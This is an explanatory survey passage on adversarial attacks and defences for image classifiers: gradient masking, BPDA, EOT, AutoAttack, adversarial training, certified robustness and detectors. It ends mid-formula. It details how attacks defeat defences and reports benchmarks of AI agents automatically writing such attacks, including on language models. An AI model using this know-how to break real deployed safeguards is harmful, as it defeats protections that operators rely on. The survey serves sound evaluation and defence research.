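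One successful attack is enough to break a defence, but showing that it works means ruling out every attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof for one faulty line without disproving the theorem. Similarly, a flaw in the evaluation is reason enough not to believe a robustness claim, even if nobody has yet broken the defence.

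### Gradients that lead nowhere

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack all follow a gradient. A defence can stop them by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design. They describe three kinds and a way to overcome each.

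Shattered gradients arise when a defence contains an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 114, 115 and 116 all become 112, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack makes no progress. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can raise 115 to 121, which rounds to 128. To find such changes, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the image through the real defence but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when working backwards from the loss to the pixels. For rounding, the approximation can return its input unchanged, because the rounded image is close to the original. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

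Random gradients come from defences that shift, resize or add noise to each image differently every time. A change that works for one random draw may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

where f is the classifier and each tᵢ is a separate random transformation. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of n, so 100 draws reduce it to about a tenth.

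Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a computation in a loop, for instance to clean the image before classifying it. The gradient through the loop is the product of the slopes from each round. If each slope is 0.5, the product after 50 rounds is about 10⁻¹⁵, and if each is 2, it is about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid the loop by choosing a function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, writing the image as x = h(z), and searching over z.

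Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They examined nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Within each paper's threat model, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The attacks reduced the six defences' accuracy to between 0% and 9%, not counting any adversarial training their designers had added. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both trained on adversarial examples, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

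### Thirteen defences and one in detail

Testing then appeared to improve. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from leading conferences, including several detectors.

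Almost all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had already faced an adaptive attack in their original evaluation. But the designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the original ones. In most cases they looked for a loss that gradient descent could optimise and that accurately measured the attack's success. Some of the original losses did not measure success accurately, so even a perfect optimiser might have reached the highest loss without producing a wrong label.

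One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask its gradients. It keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10 become 0.90, 0.80, 0 and 0. If a faint change to the image raises the third output to 0.81, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.81 and 0. Such jumps in many layers make the final scores jump too, in ways the gradient does not predict.

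On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the designers reported robust accuracy of 13.1% for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one trained on adversarial examples. They ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps without repeating them. They also tried adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. But such attacks are often weak, because two networks of the same design can differ greatly internally. The designers did not try attacks that query the defended network.

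Tramèr and colleagues first ran 400 steps of PGD. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the network's output along a random direction from a test image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient was correct on each flat stretch but did not apply beyond it.

An attack can ignore the local slope and estimate the average slope over a wider area. At each step, the attack tested here used 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, with alterations about as large as the largest change allowed. After 100 steps, or two million copies per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the one trained on adversarial examples.

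Adversarial training does far better without k-Winners-Take-All. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget, so adding the defence had made adversarial training worse. A likely reason is that adversarial training uses an attack to generate its training images, and masked gradients weaken that attack too.

### AutoAttack as a minimum

Designing an attack for every defence takes expertise, and many designers test their own work with badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a standard alternative called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

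- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows, going back each time to the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss follows the same procedure but aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
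- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and needs only the model's output scores for up to 5,000 queries.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy has a weakness that a designer can trigger by accident. Take the toy photograph with logits 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for nematode, and multiply all the logits by 1,000. The label stays the same, but the probability of "panda" is now so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero. The basic DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

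DLR = −( Z(x)ᵧ − max{Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Here Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the photograph, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. One CIFAR-10 defence in the tests had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% with DLR loss.

Each of the four attacks in AutoAttack was outperformed by another on at least one model. At worst, the cross-entropy version of APGD was 89 percentage points behind the best attack, Square Attack was 70 behind and FAB was 59 behind, while the DLR version of APGD was never more than 12 behind. Using all four together, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models without random components. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of the models and more than 30 for 8.

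Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack, and k-Winners-Take-All shows why. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one model with this defence from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, which would have been enough to show that the original evaluation was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy much further, to 0.16%, with an attack built for the defence, though the two teams may not have tested exactly the same network. Of the attacks that make up AutoAttack, FAB found no adversarial examples for the model. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, brought accuracy down to 20.4% on its own, as one would expect if the gradients were the problem.

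### Testing the attack as well as the defence

Some results should not occur if a white-box attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five as signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.
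- An unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified, although the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

The last sign still appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for votes, where one iterated attack left a network with 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255. That budget allows any pixel to take any value. The study attributes the attack's failure to the cross-entropy loss.

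Inspecting a defence's components is not enough to rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models with no component known to shatter gradients.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore propose an active test, which plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
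2. Take a test image and make random altered versions of it, usually 999 inside the budget and one at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the version at the edge in one class and all the others, with the original, in a second class. The version at the edge is now an adversarial example by construction.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, and repeat the procedure for other test images.

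An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The tester also runs a purely random search, because if that can pass too, the test is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. One of the other two, by Sarkar and colleagues (2021), had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had a bug that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

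An evaluation can pass the active test and still be flawed. One passed even though its attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the original prediction was wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The active test cannot detect this mistake because its two-class network makes no errors before the attack. In another case, the test was too easy because random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

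### A promising defence, measured again

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, looked more convincing than most. It feeds the network several noisy copies of an image together, at different resolutions. It then predicts a label from each of several layers and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents any one layer from dominating. It needs no adversarial training. Its gradients also seemed meaningful, because an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features.

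In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its designers' code and found severe gradient masking. The loss surface had many spikes, mostly because of the random noise. The original attack passed the active test on only 60% of images, and they then strengthened it in stages. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255.

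| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more steps, more random draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The change that most improved the attack on CIFAR-10 was replacing CrossMax with a simple average while computing the adversarial images, then testing those images against the full defence. CrossMax had kept gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples that still existed.

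These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by several points, but a drop from 62% to 11% is much too large to be chance. They do not cover the larger, non-public models that produced the defence's best published results.

Fort found that a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation let the changes to the images grow to as much as ten times the permitted size. Zhang and colleagues corrected their claims and now recommend saving the finished adversarial images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

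### Can AI agents write the attacks?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues stated that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a strong adaptive attack on an image defence usually meant that a person wrote code that then broke the defence. Computers already did the searching, so only writing the code remained to be automated.

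Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well AI agents, language models that can run programs and act on the results, break defences. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching examples, but only 37% of defences in their original research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

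The benchmark, described in a March 2025 preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), contains 24 exercise-style defences and 51 real implementations. It counts a defence as broken when accuracy under attack falls below half of clean accuracy. The best agent on real code at that time, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to complete four tasks in order. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, so it never had a chance to test the robustness of the other 20. It made 22 of the 31 differentiable, carried out a working single-step attack on 13, and extended it to a successful iterated attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that the old version lacks. The agents also failed to find a fix when a gradient could be computed but did not lead to a successful attack.

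Memorisation may partly explain some of the successes, since researchers had already published attacks on several of these defences and those attacks may have been in the models' training data. The effect is probably small, because the success rate hardly improved when Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the relevant attack paper.

The 2020 statement was right that an attack has to be adapted to the defence, as AutoAttack's results on k-Winners-Take-All and "Ensemble everything everywhere" confirm, but wrong to conclude that only people could adapt it. The 37% comes from 2025 models, and the share is probably higher now because coding agents have improved so much. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents working without human help had designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposed such automated search as the minimum test for any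 new defence.

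## How much robustness do training and mathematical guarantees provide, and at what cost?

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, has held up better under re-testing than other defences. At ε = 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 models trained this way still classify about 74% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks tried. An ordinary network classifies none correctly. Mathematical guarantees cover fewer images, but no future attack can invalidate them.

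### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a minimax problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's parameters, δ is the change to the image and E is the average over the training data. Two nested loops solve it approximately:

1. The inner loop holds the parameters fixed and runs an attack, usually 10 steps of PGD, to find a change to each image that raises the loss.
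2. The outer loop holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.

The inner loop then uses the updated network to attack the next batch of images, so the attacks target the network's current weaknesses. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

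A single FGSM step in the inner loop takes much less compute, but the network may learn to resist only that step and lose its resistance to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet18 reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much compute.

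Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly, called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then fell as training continued. Remedies include using the network saved at the peak and training on more images.

Many of the best models use a variant called TRADES, which separates getting the label right from keeping it stable. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give its loss as

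L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output probabilities, and β sets the weight of this term. A larger β should trade some clean accuracy for more robust accuracy, but beyond some point robust accuracy can stop rising. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3, then fell to 70.7% at β = 6.

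### Larger models and synthetic images

On RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best figure reached 65.9% with a model from 2020, 70.7% with one from early 2023 and 73.7% with one from 2024. Much of the later improvement came from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from pictures and can therefore turn pure noise into a new picture. The 2024 model used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

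Wu and colleagues measured how synthetic images affect a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Share of generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40 steps of PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The 17-point gain in robust accuracy fits the theoretical argument of Schmidt and colleagues that learning to withstand attacks takes more data than ordinary learning. Clean accuracy also rose by 17 points. Much of the clean accuracy that this network appeared to lose through robust training was therefore due to having too few images.

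Adding computing power alone helps much less. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models and found that the best robust accuracy grew as the 0.01 power of training computation. By that formula, ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%, while carbon emissions would grow almost ninefold. Synthetic data, the choice of loss function and model size mattered most.

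Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues went up to 100 million in their scaling experiments and also varied how realistic the images were. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for images of a given quality, has the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited images. Less realistic images raise E, so using more of them cannot fully make up for their quality.

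The fit implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images, with the same total computation. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the older network, which had 267 million parameters. They then used more computation to train their 73.7% model, which has a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

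### The current records

That model still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, whose newest entries date from 2024. Another 2024 entry, MeanSparse, would lead with 75.28% if the ranking used AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse takes Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. An attack using BPDA, which substitutes smooth approximations for operations that block gradients, reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the addition.

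The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the stronger attack, slightly below the 42.66% listed for the network it is built on. The apparent gains were therefore probably due to gradient masking.

Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, published in 2025 and not included in the table, has 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It has no added operation like MeanSparse's, so there is less reason to expect a large drop under an adaptive attack, but such an attack could still lower its robust accuracy.

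Work on small networks also shows that a defence's measured benefit depends on the attack used to test it. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module that rescales a ResNet-18's internal signals. Robust accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points under 20 steps of PGD, but by only 3 points, from 44.3% to 47.3%, under AutoAttack.

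Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, where the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. They trained a network of a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training with a one-step attack on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, then finished briefly with a three-step attack on full-size images. In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2 points.

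### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the figure for a comparable model trained in the ordinary way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture |
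|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, since the best ordinary models also differ in design and sometimes in training data. It is still rough because, for about half the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, and the others barely change.

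These averages include models from as far back as 2018, and newer ones lose less clean accuracy. The most robust ImageNet model in the comparison has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, though it too uses MeanSparse. Its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model, compared with an average gap of 17.9 points. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' robust transformer has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for reference, which reaches 94.8%.

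Robustness can still reduce accuracy on unaltered images. An ordinary network given the same synthetic images and computation might improve too, and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* makes only 5 errors per 1,000 unaltered images, compared with about 63 for Bartoldson and colleagues' model. For an operator who rarely faces attacks, those extra errors could outweigh the benefit.

### A ceiling below 100%

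Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic training images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. More efficient training methods could reduce the computation needed, but the ceiling also raises the question of whether the remaining 10% of images still have a correct label after the attack.

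Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. If people labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

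Some of the attacked pictures no longer showed their original class clearly. Others looked enough like a different class that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with a pattern that means little to people. A robust network is unaffected by many such patterns, so the attack has to add something closer to the features of another class.

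The other 10% can't all be attributed to the attack, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and the three people also mislabelled some of the originals. By a stricter count, an attacked image was still valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set.

People could not reliably label these 727 images, so by definition they are not adversarial examples. If an altered picture of a horse now looks like a dog, the benchmark still counts "horse" as correct, though a person would call it an error. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. The model is still 17 points behind people, so invalid images explain only part of its failures.

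Three labellers from the team that built the model are too few to estimate the ceiling precisely, and their labels are an imperfect comparison because the attack targeted the network, not people. But the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% at ε = 8/255 is the right target. A better test would remove invalid images or set each image's perturbation budget by how much the image can change before people see something else.

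### Changes that training did not include

The inner loop searches for only one kind of change, but some of the resistance it builds carries over to other kinds. Wang and colleagues trained their large model only against L∞ attacks, yet it beat the previous best L∞-trained models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 points under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes to pixel values. However, all three kinds of attack make small changes to individual pixel values.

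Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested much more visible changes, including coloured geometric masks, blur and noise, added objects and artistic renderings. They set no perturbation budget and used no gradients. Across 36 image models, mostly without adversarial training, they fitted the average attack success rate, in per cent, as

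55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula gives an attack success rate of about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. Ten times more data lowers the rate by about 3 points, compared with about 13 points for ten times more parameters. The two effects are hard to separate because larger models also tended to be trained on more data. Data quality mattered too, as DINOv2-G had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%, narrowly beating models trained on about 155 times as many images.

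Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet50 on masked images. The fine-tuned network generalised to new mask shapes but not to new colours. Six people labelled masked pictures from ten classes with more than 93% accuracy even under the heaviest masks, so the objects were still recognisable. Training can evidently teach a network to ignore one disturbance without teaching it to recognise the object under others. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that ImageNet models trained to be robust to L∞ attacks do not necessarily categorise images as people do.

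### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove the attack from the image without changing the classifier. The usual method adds random noise to mask the attacker's faint pattern, then runs a diffusion model to remove the noise and rebuild a natural-looking picture, which an ordinary classifier labels. Too little noise leaves some of the attack in place, and too much erases details that the classifier needs.

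Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which defends a classifier without retraining it or choosing an attack in advance. They reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, which would have beaten the best adversarially trained model of the time by about four points. But DiffPure combines random noise with a long chain of denoising steps, and both interfere with gradient attacks.

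Lee and Kim (2023) re-tested the purifier with PGD, averaging the gradient over many random draws and computing it through a shortened version of the denoising chain. Robust accuracy fell to around 50%, well below what adversarial training achieved at the time. The purifier provides some protection, but much less than the first evaluation suggested.

Randomness also makes the result depend on how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one wrong label, and an attacked image with a 90% chance of getting the correct label each time has only a 35% chance of getting it ten times in a row. RobustBench avoids these difficulties by accepting only defences with useful gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, so its table does not show how purification compares with adversarial training.

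### Guarantees from bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label of a particular image. One way to obtain the proof is bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out, layer by layer, the range every number in the network can take. If the lowest possible logit for "panda" is above the highest possible logit for every other class, the label must stay "panda".

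If each input to a weighted sum can change by at most ε, the sum can change by at most ε times the total of the absolute weights. In the earlier example, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and ε = 8/255, that limit is about 0.96 in either direction. A score of 1.2 therefore can't fall below about 0.24, so its sign is certified, but a score of 0.5 can't be certified because its sign could change.

In a deep network, the ranges become wider than they need to be. Suppose two units both copy the same pixel, whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up over many layers, until the method cannot prove an image robust even when no attack could change its classification. Tighter methods track how the units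 depend on one another, or split the problem into cases, but need more computation.

Designers can also train a network to keep its bounds tight, by minimising the loss on the worst outputs the bounds allow. This limits what the network can learn. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model from 2020 with provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and clean accuracy of 44.73%. That clean accuracy is 54.8 points below the best ordinary model, the largest gap among the CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench*.

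In return, the guarantee provides a proven lower limit on accuracy under attack. This limit is the certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness throughout the budget. The 2020 model has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 32.24% and that figure. For Bartoldson and colleagues' model, 73.71% is only an upper limit, and no proof gives a comparable lower limit.

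Certified accuracy at this budget has improved slowly. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reached about 40% with a network built so that no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. Under an 8/255 attack, the leading logit can fall, and any other can rise, by at most 8/255, so a lead above 16/255 proves that the attack cannot change the prediction. The 2026 work on distillation still uses seven-layer networks, and its largest dataset is TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255.

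### Guarantees from noise

Randomised smoothing scales to large networks because it does not analyse their layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the top class has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change with an L2 length below

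R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the returned label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The proof relies on the fact that changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The share of copies labelled "panda" therefore cannot fall quickly, whichever network labels them. The formula gives the distance at which, in the worst case, another class could become as common as "panda".

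Take σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16

The certificate does not cover the standard L∞ budget of 8/255, even though the network gave the same label to 99% of the noisy copies. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 1.74, which is larger than the certified radius. The certificate covers any L∞ change up to about 5.3/255. Covering 8/255 with the same probabilities would require a σ of 0.75, and noise that strong hides most of a small picture whose values run from 0 to 1.

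Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so it is estimated by running the network on noisy copies of the image. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.99993. For σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to about 1.9, however stable the network is. Certifying one image also takes 100,000 runs of the network, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

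Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) raised this to 71% by putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the added noise. Purification also combines these two models, but here the certificate comes from a vote over many noisy copies of the image, so it does not depend on an attack having failed.

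The 71% applies to a much smaller attack budget than the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues measured on ImageNet. If an attacker changes every value in a 224 × 224 photograph equally, an L2 length of 0.5 allows a change of only a third of a grey level per value. Wang and colleagues' L∞ budget allows 4 levels per value, about twelve times as much.

A certificate also covers only the kind and size of change it was computed for. A rotation, a crop or a sticker can alter many pixels by large amounts and fall outside any of these budgets. Within its budget, a certificate guarantees that the label will not change, but the label may still be wrong. Testers can count the certified images with correct labels because they know the correct labels, but an operator who receives a new photograph has no correct label to check against. At budgets as large as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a certificate may guarantee that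 the network still labels a picture as a horse after an attacker has made it look like a dog.

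## Why have detectors of adversarial images been circumvented?

A detector can reject an adversarial image without working out what the image shows, so it could protect a classifier that is easy to fool. Many detectors catch nearly all the attacks in their designers' tests, but attackers who know how these detectors work have evaded most of them. Detectors usually look for a side effect of existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about the side effect can compute an adversarial image without it.

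### What detectors look for

Most detectors belong to one of four families, each relying on a different supposed property of adversarial images:

- **A second network** trains on ordinary and adversarial images and learns to tell them apart. It relies on adversarial changes having a recognisable pattern, either in the pixels or in the classifier's internal activity.
- **Statistics of inputs or activations** measure such things as how neighbouring pixels depend on one another. They rely on adversarial images having unusual values.
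- **Consistency checks** add noise, blur the image or switch off random parts of the network, then see whether the output changes. They rely on a false label being more fragile than a true one.
- **Distance in feature space** compares the image's representation in a late layer with those of training images that have the same label. It relies on a false "gibbon" lying further from real gibbons than another real gibbon would.

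### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner used their own L2 method to attack ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. A fully informed attacker defeated all ten, and six did much worse than their designers had believed even against an unaware attacker, who tries to fool only the classifier. One reason the six did worse was that their designers had tested them on weak attacks. A detector that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of Carlini and Wagner's, while rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

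One of the better detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, shows how this happened. They computed adversarial versions of the MNIST digits and retrained the classifier with an eleventh class for them. When the attacker didn't know about the detector, the retrained network caught 98.5% of the adversarial images and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained network, treating the eleventh class as another class to avoid, and every attempt succeeded. The mean L2 length of the change rose by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping the network's parameters secret would not have helped much. An attacker who trained a copy on different data fooled the real network 98% of the time, the same rate as without the detector, with changes only 4% larger.

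If the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to combine the two models first. Let Z(x) be the classifier's logits and D(x) the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects the image. Carlini and Wagner added an extra class with the logit

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

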